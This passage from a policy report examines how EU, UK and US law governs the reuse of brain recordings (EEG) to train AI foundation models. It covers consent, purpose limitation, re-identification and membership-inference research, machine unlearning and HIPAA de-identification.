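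The classification determines whether the company needs the customer's consent. For ordinary personal data, a company can often rely instead on its contract with the customer or on its "legitimate interests", which it must weigh against the customer's. Neither is sufficient for special category data, so a consumer company will usually need explicit consent to use them.

One solution would be to add neural data to the list. Digital Watch's *Neurotechnology and privacy* summarises a May 2025 European debate on whether to do this and whether the GDPR and Convention 108+ are adequate. Adding neural data would settle the argument about focus scores, but it would require a definition, and the US experience suggests that companies and lawyers would then argue about whether the definition covers wristbands.

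Tech Policy Press' *Neurodata the new epicenter of data protection* notes that the European Data Protection Supervisor, the Spanish data protection agency and the British regulator have all published on neural data, but it describes guidance for the industry as lacking. It adds that many of the companies in one review of consumer neurotechnology were based in countries with comprehensive data protection laws, which already require companies to tell customers how they use personal data.

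### Changing the purpose under the GDPR

The GDPR allows a company to collect data only for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes, and forbids later uses that are incompatible with them. Consent also has to be specific. The company from the previous section, whose customers agreed only to sleep scoring, therefore cannot treat that agreement as consent to build a drowsiness alert for drivers. It can ask customers for new consent or try to show that the new purpose is compatible with the old one.

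To judge compatibility, the company has to consider how closely the purposes are linked, the context in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data are, the possible consequences for the people concerned, and safeguards such as encryption. The driver alert does badly on most of these factors. Customers bought a sleep aid, which has little to do with a product for hauliers, and the recordings are intimate. The company's best argument is about consequences, because the alert would judge drivers and not the people who wore the headband. The test covers only the people whose data the company is reusing, so harm to the drivers, the main worry about function creep in this case, hardly counts.

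If the recordings are special category data, the company would need explicit consent or another exception to the general ban on using such data, even if it passed the test.

The GDPR does not treat further use of personal data for scientific research as incompatible with the original purpose, provided the organisation adopts safeguards, which should include replacing names with codes where possible. The regulation's preamble calls for a broad reading of "scientific research" that includes technological development and privately funded work, so a headset company could argue that training a decoder counts as research.

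The European Data Protection Supervisor took a narrower view in a 2020 opinion. It thought the special rules should apply to research that aims to increase society's collective knowledge, rather than to research that mainly serves private interests. A university team that publishes a seizure detector would qualify, while a company that keeps its drowsiness model secret probably would not. This seems the better reading, because under the broader one almost any AI product development could count as research. But companies can draw a respectable argument for the broader reading from the preamble, and the opinion does not bind the courts.

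Organisations that want to use special category data for research without explicit consent also need a basis in EU or national law, so whether they can do so varies between countries. A separate EU regulation, the European Health Data Space, creates its own system for reusing medical records.

Emotiv described its reuse of customers' brain recordings as research, which brought it under a strict consent rule in Chile. The same description could help a company in the EU avoid asking for consent again. The GDPR's right to deletion also has an exception where deletion would seriously impair research, so a customer who objects later might not get the recordings removed.

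European regulators are trying to clarify this. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, adopted guidelines on scientific research and opened them for public comment until 25 June 2026, according to Digital Watch's *EDPB adopts scientific research data guidelines and Europrivacy opinions*. It also formed a team to finish separate guidelines on anonymisation, which could matter just as much because truly anonymous data fall outside the GDPR. A strict standard would make it hard for a company to claim that coded EEG files are anonymous and so free to reuse.

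### The AI Act's ban on emotion recognition

Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work and in educational institutions. Companies may not sell a system for this purpose, and employers and schools may not use one. According to the Act's preamble, such systems are unreliable, partly because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and workers and students are in a weak position to object.

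Consent makes no difference, which is the clearest contrast with UNESCO's approach, where a worker could opt in to neurotechnology that monitors their emotions.

The ban also avoids much of the American dispute over definitions. The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data. Its definition of biometric data includes physiological and behavioural characteristics and, unlike the GDPR's, does not require that the data identify anyone. EEG very likely qualifies, and so do a camera image of someone's face and a pulse reading. The ban would therefore still apply to an employer who replaced an EEG headband with a camera.

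There is an exception for systems intended for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission interpreted it narrowly in guidelines published in February 2025. For example, they do not allow an employer to monitor staff for general stress or burnout, even if it says it wants to protect their health.

The ban also covers only emotions. According to the preamble, these include states such as happiness, anger and embarrassment but not physical states such as pain or fatigue, so systems that detect fatigue in professional pilots and drivers to prevent accidents are not covered. The haulage firm's drowsiness alert is therefore outside the ban, although other rules may limit what the firm does with the warnings. It is less clear whether the ban covers measuring attention. The Commission's guidelines treat a school's use of emotion recognition to infer students' interest and attention as prohibited.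 However, a seller could describe the same measurement as cognitive workload and argue that this is not an emotion.

The ban does little to limit secondary use because it covers selling and using a system in particular places, not the recordings used to train it. A developer could train an emotion decoder on old headband recordings and sell it to advertisers for testing commercials on volunteers at home. The Act lists most other emotion recognition systems as high-risk, so their makers face extra duties instead of a ban. Even so, banning the workplace product removes one reason to build it, which may protect people better than requiring another consent form.

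### The Council of Europe's draft guidelines

In June 2026 the committee that oversees Convention 108 was still revising its guidelines on neural data. One of its two expert advisers, Marcello Ienca, co-wrote one of the founding papers on neurorights in 2017. The committee told its secretariat to prepare a new version, which it planned to adopt at a meeting on 18–20 November. The provisions below come from earlier drafts and may have changed since.

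The Council of Europe's *Draft Guidelines on Data Protection in the context of neuroscience and neurotechnologies* (February 2026) defines neural data as all personal data derived from a person's brain or nervous system. It also defines a wider category, "mental information", which covers thoughts, emotions, intentions and the like. Mental information can come from neural data, behaviour, questionnaires or wearable sensors, and under the draft it should have heightened protection where it could reveal something sensitive. The draft therefore covers much the same data as UNESCO's Recommendation, while keeping "neural data" as a narrower term.

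The drafters had not agreed on how sensitive neural data are. An earlier version, the Council of Europe's *Draft Guidelines on Data Protection in the context of neurosciences* (2025), called them "inherently sensitive". The February draft keeps that phrase but also includes an alternative, that neural data may be sensitive "depending on the context". The seller of a focus headband would have to treat every recording as sensitive under the first wording, but could argue under the second that its own recordings reveal nothing intimate.

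The February draft limits that argument by telling governments to consider both the data and the inferences someone is reasonably likely to draw from them. It identifies four types of inference as especially risky: decoding what a person sees or means, recognising emotions, predicting neurological or psychiatric conditions, and predicting intentions, preferences or behaviour. Under this test, the same recording could become more sensitive as decoders improve. That would partly address Cathy Kipp's worry about what a decoder could extract in five years.

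The 2025 version deals more directly with AI training. It acknowledges that purpose limitation is difficult for neural data because a recording contains a continuous mixture of signals, and it is hard to isolate only those that a particular purpose requires. It says organisations should therefore regularly review whether all the data they use still fit the purpose. If the processing no longer does, they should stop it and permanently delete the data.

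The 2025 draft suggests that developers test machine learning in environments where the processing has no consequences for the people concerned, and that they delete all personal data when a test ends. Deletion would prevent a company from building an archive for later projects, which goes further than most US state laws. But the deletion duty refers to personal data, so a developer might delete all the recordings and keep a model trained on them.

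The February draft also suggests, very tentatively, that governments consider restricting the processing of neural data to closed environments, such as the user's own device. The 2017 *Nature* paper had recommended something similar. Such a restriction would make secondary use much harder, since a company cannot reuse recordings it never receives.

### The UK's planned guidance

The UK kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU but has since amended it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 defines scientific research to include commercial work that can reasonably be described as scientific. A headset company can therefore claim the research allowance more easily in the UK than in the EU. The Act also lets ministers add special categories of data by regulation, so they could add neural data without a new statute.

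The British regulator, now called the Information Commission, plans to open a public consultation on neural data guidance in early 2027. Robert McCombe, its adviser on emerging technology, told the OECD webinar that this was a rare opportunity to provide certainty, because the latest consumer devices are not yet in wide use. The Commission has been working with the innovation charity Nesta to gather views from the public and people in the field.

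An earlier report by the regulator, then called the ICO, warned of a significant risk of discrimination outside medicine, particularly at work, if companies build inaccurate information into neurotechnology products. The report left out inferences from eye movements, gait and heart rate, which the regulator had covered in its work on biometric technologies. If the new guidance divides the subject the same way, employers that track drowsiness with a headband will have to consult a different document from those that use a camera, even though the same data protection law applies to both.

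## Training AI models on neural data

A developer who wants to train AI on old brain recordings without asking for consent can try removing the names, because most privacy laws do not cover data that nobody can link to a person. The developer can also try deleting the recordings after training and keeping only the model. Either approach may be reasonable, since unnamed recordings and finished models may pose little risk to the people recorded. The risk depends on what a recording reveals without a name and how much of it remains in the model.

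### How a brain foundation model learns

A conventional seizure detector, like a speech decoder, learns from labelled recordings. Medical labels are slow to produce, and Hanley and colleagues note that specialists may spend days on recordings that yield only seconds or minutes of relevant activity. A brain foundation model needs no labels for most of its training. Its developers hide parts of each recording and train the model to fill them in, using the hidden parts as the correct answers.

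*LaBraM at Scale* (2026), by researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, Fudan University and Microsoft Research Asia, describes the process for EEG. The team gathered as many public datasets as it could, converted the recordings to 200 measurements a second and matched the electrode names, since laboratories use different caps. It cut most recordings into windows of 4 to 16 seconds, then divided each window into patches of one second of signal from one electrode. Four seconds from a 64-electrode cap makes 256 patches. The software hides half of the patches, and the model has to predict them from the rest. The largest training set contained 35 million windows.

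Masked prediction of this sort is the dominant method, according to the survey *EEG-FM-Compass* (2026), though models differ in what they predict. The most direct target is the signal itself. Training then minimises the average squared error over the hidden patches:

L = (1/|M|) Σₚ ‖xₚ − x̂ₚ‖²

Here M is the set of hidden patches, xₚ is the true signal in patch p, and x̂ₚ is the model's prediction. In LaBraM, a separate network first assigns each patch one of a limited set of codes. The main model then predicts the code of each hidden patch instead of its signal, much as a language model predicts a missing word.

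To do this well, a model has to learn which rhythms tend to occur together and how activity at one electrode relates to activity at the others. Developers then adapt it to a task with a much smaller set of labelled recordings, either by adjusting the whole model or by freezing it and training a simple classifier on its output. Hanley and colleagues report that a model called BrainWave needed only five examples to detect early Alzheimer's disease accurately.

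The gains so far are moderate. The LaBraM team tested its models on 23 tasks, including sleep staging, emotion recognition and the prediction of personal traits. The best version averaged 59%, 3.6 percentage points above the strongest competing model. On several tasks, a small network trained from scratch outperformed the team's large models.

### Whose recordings the models learn from

The largest collection in *LaBraM at Scale* holds 79,910 hours of EEG from 505 datasets, and almost two-thirds of it comes from two medical sources. Temple University Hospital in Philadelphia supplied 22,158 hours, from an archive covering more than 14,000 patients, according to Hanley and colleagues. Another 28,583 hours come from I-CARE, a collection of intensive care recordings from people in a coma after cardiac arrest. The rest includes sleep studies and experiments with volunteers who looked at pictures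 or watched film clips.

*REVE* (El Ouahidi, Lys and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained on recordings from 25,000 people. *Spectral Considerations on Unsupervised Time-domain EEG Representation Learning with Deep Networks* (2026), which used copies of the model publicly released by its developers, puts the model's training data at over 60,000 hours from 92 datasets. Some developers rely on a single archive instead. *BrainCodes* (2026) describes a lightweight model pretrained on the Healthy Brain Network's recordings, whose subjects were aged 5 to 21, according to *Temporal Feature Extractors in EEG Foundation Models* (2026).

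Consumer companies use the same medical archives. Hanley and colleagues report that Emotiv, the company Guido Girardi sued in Chile, trained a foundation model on the Temple recordings and its proprietary data. Neurosity, another headset maker, has released a model built with the Temple recordings. The maker of the Muse headband has begun putting foundation models into its devices for sleep and other uses.

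Computing power is not much of a barrier to training AI models on neural data. *EEGDash Corpus* (2026) describes retraining REVE's base version from scratch on public recordings in 23.5 hours on 16 graphics processors. A start-up or a university group can afford that, so recordings are scarcer than computing power.

However, developers may not always want more hours of the same kind of recordings. Hanley and colleagues saw no sign that brain foundation models had exhausted the gains from extra data, and expected demand to keep growing. But *LaBraM at Scale* found that performance peaked at an estimated 22,000 hours of recordings for its smallest model and about 40,000 for the next size up. It also found that a varied collection did better than a larger one that came almost entirely from Temple.

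Larger models could presumably make use of more neural data. *Recasting Vision-Language Models as EEG Foundation Models for Clinical Neurodiagnostics* (2026) reports that even small image models are trained on about 500 times as much data as EEG models. It estimates that increasing EEG data 400-fold would require four years of recordings from every epilepsy monitoring unit in the United States. Developers would have to draw on many new sources, each with its own consent terms.

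### What the people recorded agreed to

Volunteers in laboratory studies normally sign a consent form for a particular experiment, often with a clause about sharing the data. Hospital patients usually have an EEG because a doctor ordered one. A patient in a coma cannot consent, so permission has to come from relatives, an ethics committee or, later, the patient. A model trained on 505 datasets combines data from all three groups.

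Hanley and colleagues found that the terms attached to shared datasets vary widely. Some forbid malicious use or re-identification. Others use phrases as broad as "agree for future research on health and disease", and some allow commercial use. Almost nobody who signed a consent form 15 years ago can have expected their data to train a general-purpose brain model.

Their central argument is that labels used to protect people by accident. A recording labelled for seizures was useful for building seizure detectors and little else, so even a patient who gave very broad consent could roughly foresee how it would be used. Masked training removes that limit because any recording can contribute to any later application. They imagine a research team that trains a diagnostic model on old recordings and releases it openly. A surveillance firm then turns the model into a product that tracks employees'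 stress and attention, which neither the patients nor the researchers could reasonably have expected.

The scenario is hypothetical, and the paper describes problems more than it measures them. The surveillance firm would also need labelled recordings of stressed or inattentive people to adapt the model. The gains in *LaBraM at Scale* were moderate, so the old hospital data might contribute only a little to the finished product. But even a small contribution matters to someone who would have refused to make it, and hospital archives are already being mixed with company data.

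The paper recommends that new consent forms mention general-purpose training and possible commercial, non-medical uses. For old datasets, developers should check the original terms and exclude any dataset whose terms were not written with this kind of training in mind, unless they obtain further authorisation or have a strong justification. When they combine datasets, they should follow the strictest terms that apply to any of them as an interim default.

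Taken literally, that default would extend one dataset's ban on commercial use to a model also trained on 504 others. Developers would more likely drop that dataset, which is technically easy. The LaBraM team removed 687,187 windows from particular people to avoid testing its models on people whose data they were trained on, although some overlap remained. The EEGDash researchers used a software setting to exclude I-CARE from one training run. Finding and reading hundreds of old consent forms is harder.

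Hanley and colleagues also explain why the people recorded have little legal leverage. Authors and photographers could sue AI companies under copyright law, but a brain recording is not an expressive work. Property law is no better, since California's Supreme Court held in *Moore v. Regents* (1990) that a patient did not own the cells from which researchers had developed a lucrative product. Medical privacy and research ethics rules apply to the institution that collects the data, but stop applying once the institution releases a de-identified copy. The state neural data laws mostly cover consumer products.

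Hanley and colleagues resist the obvious remedy of paying people for their recordings because they worry that it would pressure poorer people to sell something they would rather keep private. They prefer collective arrangements, such as data trusts and committees that control access, along with some concrete benefit for the institutions and communities that supplied the data.

### Identifying people from unnamed EEG

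Most of the US state privacy laws exclude de-identified data, which a company cannot reasonably link to a person. To use this exclusion, the company typically has to promise publicly not to re-identify anyone and has to bind recipients to the same promise. HIPAA has its own standard for hospital records. In the EU, coded data remain personal for whoever holds the key, but the Court of Justice held in September 2025 that they may not be personal for a recipient who cannot realistically identify anyone. A developer who downloads a hospital archive with code numbers in place of names could claim to be such a recipient.

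That claim would be weak if people were easy to recognise from their EEG, and in laboratory tests they often are. *A Survey on Bridging EEG Signals and Generative AI* (2025) describes a 2010 experiment that distinguished about 100 people with almost 99% accuracy. Another method reached 97% accuracy on recordings of 20 people watching a video and 12 people driving. But many such experiments train and test on recordings from a single session, so the software may partly be recognising how the cap was positioned that day.

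Muhaimin and Nagarajan (2026), in *Riemannian Suppression of Cross-Session Identity Leakage in Motor-Imagery EEG*, avoided this problem by using two public datasets, one with 9 people and the other with 54, that had two sessions per person. The subjects imagined movements, a common way to control a BCI. The attacker receives one session in which every recording is labeled with a person's code number, and must match recordings from the other session to the same people.

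The attacks mostly rely on how the electrodes vary together. If X holds the signals from all electrodes over T time points, the matrix

C = XXᵀ / T

records how strongly each pair of electrodes rises and falls in step. One person's matrices cluster around an average that differs from everyone else's, and they spread around it in a characteristic way. The best attack assigned 90.8% of short recordings correctly in both datasets, where guessing would have scored 11.1% and 1.9%. When the attacker pooled everything from a session, it matched all 9 people in the smaller dataset and 90.7% of the 54 in the larger one.

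In *Advancing Brainwave-Based Biometrics*, Fallahi, Arias-Cabarcos and Strufe (2025) used 6,007 sessions from 345 people to test whether EEG could replace a password. The equal error rate, which is the error rate when the system wrongly accepts strangers as often as it wrongly rejects the right person, rose from 6.7% when the sessions were a day apart to 14.3% after a year. Cutting the number of electrodes from 93 to as few as four, to imitate a consumer headset, increased the error relatively little.

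An error rate of 14.3% is far too high to find one person in a large archive. At that setting, a search through 10,000 strangers would produce about 1,430 false matches. These figures somewhat overstate the protection, because an attacker can use more signal, and going from one second of EEG to four cut the error by about 40%. Errors also fell as the researchers trained on more people, so the large collections that developers assemble for foundation models could improve identification as well.

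Each of these attacks starts with a reference recording of the target. A stranger who downloads the Temple archive can see that one patient's EEG is distinctive, but has nothing to compare it with. Pernet, Arvaneh and colleagues (2026), in *An expert consensus on identification likelihood in NeuroImaging data*, consider the lack of a reference recording decisive. Their panel of specialists rated 34 types of brain data from 1 to 5 on how likely it is that someone could put a name to the data, and on how well the data distinguish one person from another. Raw EEG scored 2 for naming and 3 for distinguishing. The power spectrum, which shows the signal's strength at each frequency, scored 2.5 and 4.

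The panel classed only unaltered MRI and CT scans of the head as identifiable, because software can reconstruct a face from them and match it to photographs. It found no comparable public database that links names to EEG. Pernet and colleagues complain that researchers who report "re-identification" have usually shown only that each person's brain data are unique, and that lawyers then misread the results. They also cite a study of MRI scans with the faces removed, in which identification accuracy fell from 9.6% with 157 candidates to 0.03% with 865,000.

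The panel's reasoning is convincing for a stranger trying to identify someone from EEG alone, but its ratings have limits. Only four specialists took part in the group discussion that covered EEG. The panel also excluded the age, diagnosis and other details that usually come with a recording, which may make a person easier to identify than the EEG itself does.

The more serious gap is that a headset company already has the missing reference database, because it stores its customers' EEG with their names and payment details. Hanley and colleagues ask whether such a company could compare its users' EEG with a public epilepsy archive to learn which users had been patients. Nobody has demonstrated this, and it would require matching recordings from a few dry electrodes to hospital recordings that might be 20 years old. The error rates after a single year suggest that many matches would be wrong.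 But the company could identify some patients without finding them all, and matching would become easier if models got better at ignoring differences between devices.

Public datasets with the names removed are therefore reasonably safe from strangers, but less safe from anyone who has another recording of the same person. According to Pernet and colleagues, the European Data Protection Board's Guidelines 02/2026 distinguish isolating a record within a dataset from linking it to a particular person by means reasonably likely to be available. The same file could therefore be anonymous for a university but personal data for Emotiv, if the company holds other recordings of the same people.

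Developers can also alter recordings before release. Muhaimin and Nagarajan shifted every person's cluster of matrices to a common average and evened out the spread. The best attack's success rate then fell to 15.6% on the smaller dataset and 9.9% on the larger, while movement-decoding accuracy fell by 7.0 and 2.1 percentage points, respectively. In *Bridging Privacy and Utility*, Fuhrmeister, Pelzer and colleagues (2025) used a neural network to alter EEG so that people were much harder to identify from it, but it was still useful for scoring sleep.

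Both defences preserve the information needed for one known task. Developers of a foundation model want information that future tasks might need, which could include the patterns a defence removes. There is also no way to alter the copies of older datasets that other people have already downloaded.

### What a trained model gives away

If a model stored its training recordings and could reproduce them, deleting the originals would achieve little. Language models sometimes repeat passages from their training data word for word. Hanley and colleagues think brain models probably memorise data too, but say it is unknown how anyone would extract the recordings. An attacker might give the model a distinctive fragment of someone's EEG to continue, but would need to have part of the recording already. The researchers expect the risk to grow as developers train models on brain data and text together,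 because users could then ask questions in ordinary language.

Membership inference is a less ambitious attack that aims only to determine whether a particular person's data was used to train a model. If a model was trained on an archive of epilepsy patients, that alone would reveal a diagnosis. *Pretrained, Frozen, Still Leaking* (Tai, 2026) included this attack in an audit of three EEG foundation models, including the original LaBraM. The attack scored between 0.50 and 0.70, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. However, Tai targeted the small classifiers on top of the models, so the result provides little evidence about the recordings used for pretraining.

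The evidence from heart recordings is more worrying. In *Membership Inference Attacks Expose Participation Privacy in ECG Foundation Encoders*, Wang, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2026) attacked models trained on heart signals, some of which were trained by masked reconstruction. They concluded that withholding the raw signals does not guarantee that participation stays private. Brain models might have the same weakness, but this needs to be tested.

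Tai's stronger finding concerns recordings that people feed into a model after it has been trained. The model converts each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that a company might store or share with partners instead of the EEG. Tai could not reconstruct the signal from the embeddings, but could estimate part of its power spectrum, even for people whose data had not been used to develop the attack. None of the standard defences prevented this without making the embeddings less useful. The power spectrum is also among the features Pernet's panel rated most distinctive. In its ethics statement, *BrainCodes* recommends treating such representations as identifiable data, which seems sensible because a company that deletes a customer's EEG but keeps the embedding still holds information about that customer.

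### Whether deletion reaches the model

Under the GDPR, a person can demand the deletion of personal data, so the first issue is whether a model contains any. The European Data Protection Board concluded in Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024 at the Irish regulator's request, that a trained model is not automatically anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data about the people whose data trained it and the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, even by accident, are both insignificant. Regulators must consider every means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, and they can ask the developer for documents supporting a claim of anonymity.

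A brain foundation model might pass this test. No one has publicly demonstrated extracting a training recording from one. But a lack of attempts is poor evidence of safety, and a developer that has never attacked its own model would have little evidence to give a regulator.

The opinion also considers what happens if a developer trained a model unlawfully. If the model still contains personal data, another company that wants to use it should first check how the developer made it. If the model is anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to its later use, and the earlier breach does not make that use unlawful. A headset company could therefore break the rules on consent, train an anonymous decoder and go on selling it. Regulators could still fine the company for the training and, according to the opinion, order the deletion of the dataset or even the model, where that is proportionate.

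This is guidance for regulators, and it explicitly excludes sensitive data and the compatibility of purposes, the two issues that would probably decide a case about reused EEG.

California's AB 1008, which became law alongside the state's neural data act in 2024, specifies that personal information can exist in AI systems "capable of outputting personal information". A customer could argue that the right to delete extends to such a system. It is less clear whether a model that outputs only a sleep score or an embedding can output anything about the people whose data it was trained on.

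The FTC has made companies destroy models developed with their users' data. Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, used customers' pictures to develop face recognition that it also sold to other businesses, and it kept the photos of people who had deactivated their accounts. Under a 2021 settlement, it had to delete those photos and the models and algorithms it had developed with its users' pictures. In 2022, WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to destroy any algorithms derived from data that its Kurbo app had collected from children without their parents' permission.

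Neither case involved neural data, but Everalbum's conduct is close to what Girardi feared from Emotiv. The remedy is stronger than a right to deletion because it takes away the product that made the misuse worthwhile, whether or not anyone could extract a recording from it. But customers cannot demand this remedy, because the FTC has to choose to bring a case. Both companies settled, so no court ruled on how far the FTC's power extends.

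Machine unlearning offers a less drastic option, which is to remove one person's influence and keep the rest of the model. Let A(D) be the model that a training method A produces from a dataset D, and let Dₚ be one person's recordings. Exact unlearning has to produce a model that is statistically indistinguishable from

A(D \ Dₚ)

which is the model the developer would have obtained without that person. The only general way to guarantee this is to train again from the start. Some designs reduce the cost by training separate models on separate portions of the data, so that only one needs retraining, but each then learns from less data. Approximate methods adjust the finished model to make it worse on the unwanted recordings. They are cheaper, but it is hard to prove that they have removed everything.

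The cost of retraining is a strong objection to honoring deletion requests for large language models, but a much weaker one for brain models of today's size. The EEGDash run used 376 processor-hours, which would probably cost hundreds of dollars to rent, so a company could collect deletion requests and retrain every few months. Retraining may become more expensive, since the largest LaBraM model has more than 40 times as many parameters as the one that performed best.

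Retraining also raises problems that are harder to solve. A developer can retrain a model without one person's data only if it keeps everyone else's recordings, but the Council of Europe's 2025 draft called for developers to delete personal data after testing. The developer also has to find that person's recordings, which is impossible in a properly anonymised archive. Once a developer has released a model publicly, as REVE's did, retraining doesn't change the copies that other people have downloaded and adapted.

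Even perfect unlearning may not give people what they want. It protects someone who fears that the model will leak their data. Someone who objects to helping build a product that monitors drivers can withdraw their contribution, but this won't stop the product. Removing one person's data among 25,000 makes almost no difference to a model, so a drowsiness detector would work about as well without it.

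### Notices about AI training

Vermont will join Connecticut in requiring companies to state in their privacy notices whether they collect, use or sell personal data for AI training. Connecticut's SB 1295 refers only to large language models, while Vermont's act covers large language models or artificial intelligence, according to the law firm Koley Jessen's *Vermont Becomes 24th State to Enact Comprehensive Consumer Privacy Law*.

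Vermont's extra words matter a good deal for neural data because a brain foundation model is AI but not a language model. A headset company in Connecticut could train one on its customers' EEG and truthfully state that it trains no large language models. That might change if the company connected its brain model to a language model, as the LaBraM team did when it fed its models' output into Qwen3 to handle all 23 tasks together. It would be odd for a customer's right to know to depend on whether the company connects the two.

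Neither notice prohibits anything. A company that answers "yes" has met this duty, though it still needs consent to process neural data in both states. Vermont also requires consent for a materially new purpose that is neither necessary for nor compatible with the purposes the company disclosed. If a company's notice falsely denied training AI on customers' recordings, the FTC would have a specific misstatement to act on, of the kind a vague privacy policy avoids, and could seek deletion of the model.

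Vermont also has rules for data brokers, businesses that sell information about people with whom they have no direct relationship. From January 2027, brokers must disclose at registration whether they sold data to, or shared it with, a generative AI developer in the past year, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Before handing over data, they must also verify the buyer's identity and obtain a statement of its purposes, with a promise not to use the data for anything else. These rules could reveal part of any future trade in brain recordings. They would not apply to a headset company that sells only its own customers' recordings, because it has a direct relationship with those customers.

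The notices also do not help the people whose recordings make up most of the training data. A developer that trains only on public hospital archives has no customers to notify, and if those archives count as de-identified, it does not have to notify the patients either.

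## Patients' brain recordings and the reuse of medical data

Suppose a neurologist in Ohio orders an EEG for a woman who has had two blackouts. The hospital stores the recording with her name, a technician's notes and a video of her asleep. All of this is "protected health information" under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), so the hospital generally needs her written authorisation to give it to an outside developer. But the exceptions are broad enough that her recording can be used to train a commercial AI model without anyone asking her.

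### What a hospital can do without asking

HIPAA lets a hospital use identifiable records for treatment, payment and "health care operations", which include quality improvement. The hospital could therefore check its own seizure alarm against the woman's EEG. Research needs her authorisation unless an institutional review board (IRB, a research ethics committee) or a similar privacy board waives it. The rule, as given in Emory University's *Waiver or Alteration of HIPAA*, applies regardless of who funds the research, so a company's project can qualify. The board must find that the privacy risk is minimal and that the researchers could not practicably do the work without the waiver or the identifiable data.

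*EpiScreen* (2026) describes a model for detecting epilepsy early that used identifiable clinical records, rather than EEG, from the University of Minnesota. The university's institutional review board waived consent because the records already existed. Boards elsewhere have also waived consent for the use of brain recordings. *Foundation Models for Epileptogenic Zone Identification in Drug-Resistant Epilepsy* (2026) used recordings from electrodes implanted in patients in Montreal and Brno, who had either consented in writing or were covered by an ethics committee's waiver.

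A hospital can release a recording for research as part of a "limited data set", which leaves out names but keeps dates and some location details, if the recipient signs a data use agreement. If the hospital de-identifies the recording completely, HIPAA no longer applies, and the hospital can give the file to anyone or sell it. It generally cannot do either with identifiable records unless the patient agrees.

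Some of the hospital's suppliers also have this option. A company that stores or analyses EEG for a hospital is usually a "business associate", bound by HIPAA and by its contract. HHS, the federal health department, says in its guidance that the company may de-identify records if the contract authorises it. One clause in a software agreement could therefore let a supplier keep de-identified copies of every EEG it handles and train its own models on them.

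### The two ways of de-identifying a recording

The simpler method, Safe Harbor, requires the hospital to remove 18 kinds of identifier, including names, most places smaller than a state, all dates except the year, medical record numbers, device serial numbers and full-face photographs. The hospital must also have no "actual knowledge" that what remains could identify someone. For the woman in Ohio, the hospital would remove identifiers from the file's header and the technician's notes and leave out the video, but it would normally keep the brain signal.

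Someone could argue that the EEG signal is also an identifier. The Safe Harbor checklist includes "biometric identifiers, including finger and voice prints" and any other unique identifying characteristic, and researchers can match people across EEG sessions in the laboratory. If the signal is an identifier, Safe Harbor would be useless for EEG, because the hospital would have to delete the recording. The hospital could reply that, unlike with fingerprints, no public database links EEG to names.

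The test of actual knowledge is lenient. According to HHS, reading studies on re-identification does not give a hospital actual knowledge that anyone will use those methods on its data. The hospital has no duty to ask whether a recipient can identify the patients, but it does have actual knowledge if someone tells it that the recipient can. For example, it could not use Safe Harbor to release EEGs to a headset company that had said it could match them to its customers.

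The other method, Expert Determination, suits brain data better. A qualified expert must conclude and document that the risk of an anticipated recipient identifying anyone from the data, alone or combined with other reasonably available information, is "very small". The expert can therefore consider a headset company's customer records. But HIPAA sets no number for "very small" and no expiry date for the finding, although some experts limit theirs to a few years because identification methods improve.

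Barbara Evans, David Simon and Michael Young discuss these tensions in "Safeguarding Neural Data", a 2026 article in *Neurology*. According to Mass General Brigham's summary, *Protecting Brain Data Amid Rise in Neurotechnologies*, they believe neural data are often more sensitive and harder to de-identify than other health information. The Pernet panel doubted that people could be named from raw EEG alone, but the two views are compatible if "harder" means that distinctive features are more difficult to remove from the signal than a name is to delete. Evans, Simon and Young also argue that clinicians should adopt careful practices now instead of waiting for legislators. That seems right, if only because the neurologist who orders an EEG may be the last person who handles the recording and also speaks to the patient.

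### The rules for research on people

Research that US federal agencies conduct or support also has to follow the Common Rule, which requires IRB review and informed consent. Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026) describes several ways in which a study of old recordings can avoid asking for consent again:

- The rule does not apply if the researcher cannot readily ascertain whose data they are.
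- An IRB can waive consent if the research poses no more than minimal risk, the waiver will not harm the subjects' rights and welfare, and the research is impracticable without it.
- Researchers can obtain "broad consent" at the start for types of future study, and an IRB then makes only a limited check that a new project fits.
- Secondary research on identifiable data is exempt if HIPAA already regulates it.

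The last exemption exists to avoid duplication. UNC Charlotte's *Exemption Category 4 Guidance* (2023) states that researchers still need HIPAA authorisation or a waiver. But under this exemption, a board applying HIPAA's privacy criteria may be the only outside body that reviews the project, and there may be no outside review at all if the hospital de-identifies the data first.

Volunteers in a new study get a little more warning about reuse. If researchers collect identifiable information, they must state in the consent form either that they may remove the identifiers and reuse the data without asking again, or that they will not reuse it. A form that allows reuse does not have to mention AI training.

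The Congressional Research Service says policymakers may consider whether the rule protects people well enough when researchers use identifiable data to develop AI. The rule requires regulators to re-examine what counts as identifiable every four years, and that review would be a good time to decide whether EEG data qualifies.

Some archives impose stricter terms than the law does. *Neural Signals Generate Clinical Notes in the Wild* (2026) describes a model trained on the de-identified Harvard EEG Database. The model's developers needed credentials, ethics training and a data use agreement to access the database. They limited the model to research, consistent with the database's terms, and planned to control who could download it. HIPAA required none of this for de-identified data. A contract like Harvard's can impose purpose limitation, but each hospital decides whether to require one,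 and patients have no say in the terms.

### How state neural data laws leave patients out

Most state privacy laws exempt medical data to avoid conflict with HIPAA. Colorado and Connecticut exclude protected health information, identifiable information from research under the Common Rule or the usual clinical trial standards, and information from health records that has been de-identified by HIPAA's methods. So these laws do not cover the woman's EEG while the hospital holds it, or the de-identified copy that a developer receives. The same signal from a headband she bought herself could be sensitive data that a company needs her consent to use.

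California has similar exemptions but gives de-identified data some protection. Since 2021, its privacy act has generally prohibited re-identifying patient information de-identified under HIPAA. Contracts to sell or license such data must include the prohibition and bind later recipients to it. This would help stop a headset company from finding its customers in a hospital archive. It does not limit which models a developer can train on the archive, as long as the patients stay anonymous.

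### When an implant company holds the recordings

HIPAA applies to health care providers that bill electronically, health plans, clearinghouses and their business associates. An implant company that sponsors a trial is often none of these. The surgeon's hospital is covered, but participants typically sign an authorisation that lets the hospital pass data to the sponsor. The form must include a warning that the sponsor may disclose the data further and that HIPAA may then no longer protect it.

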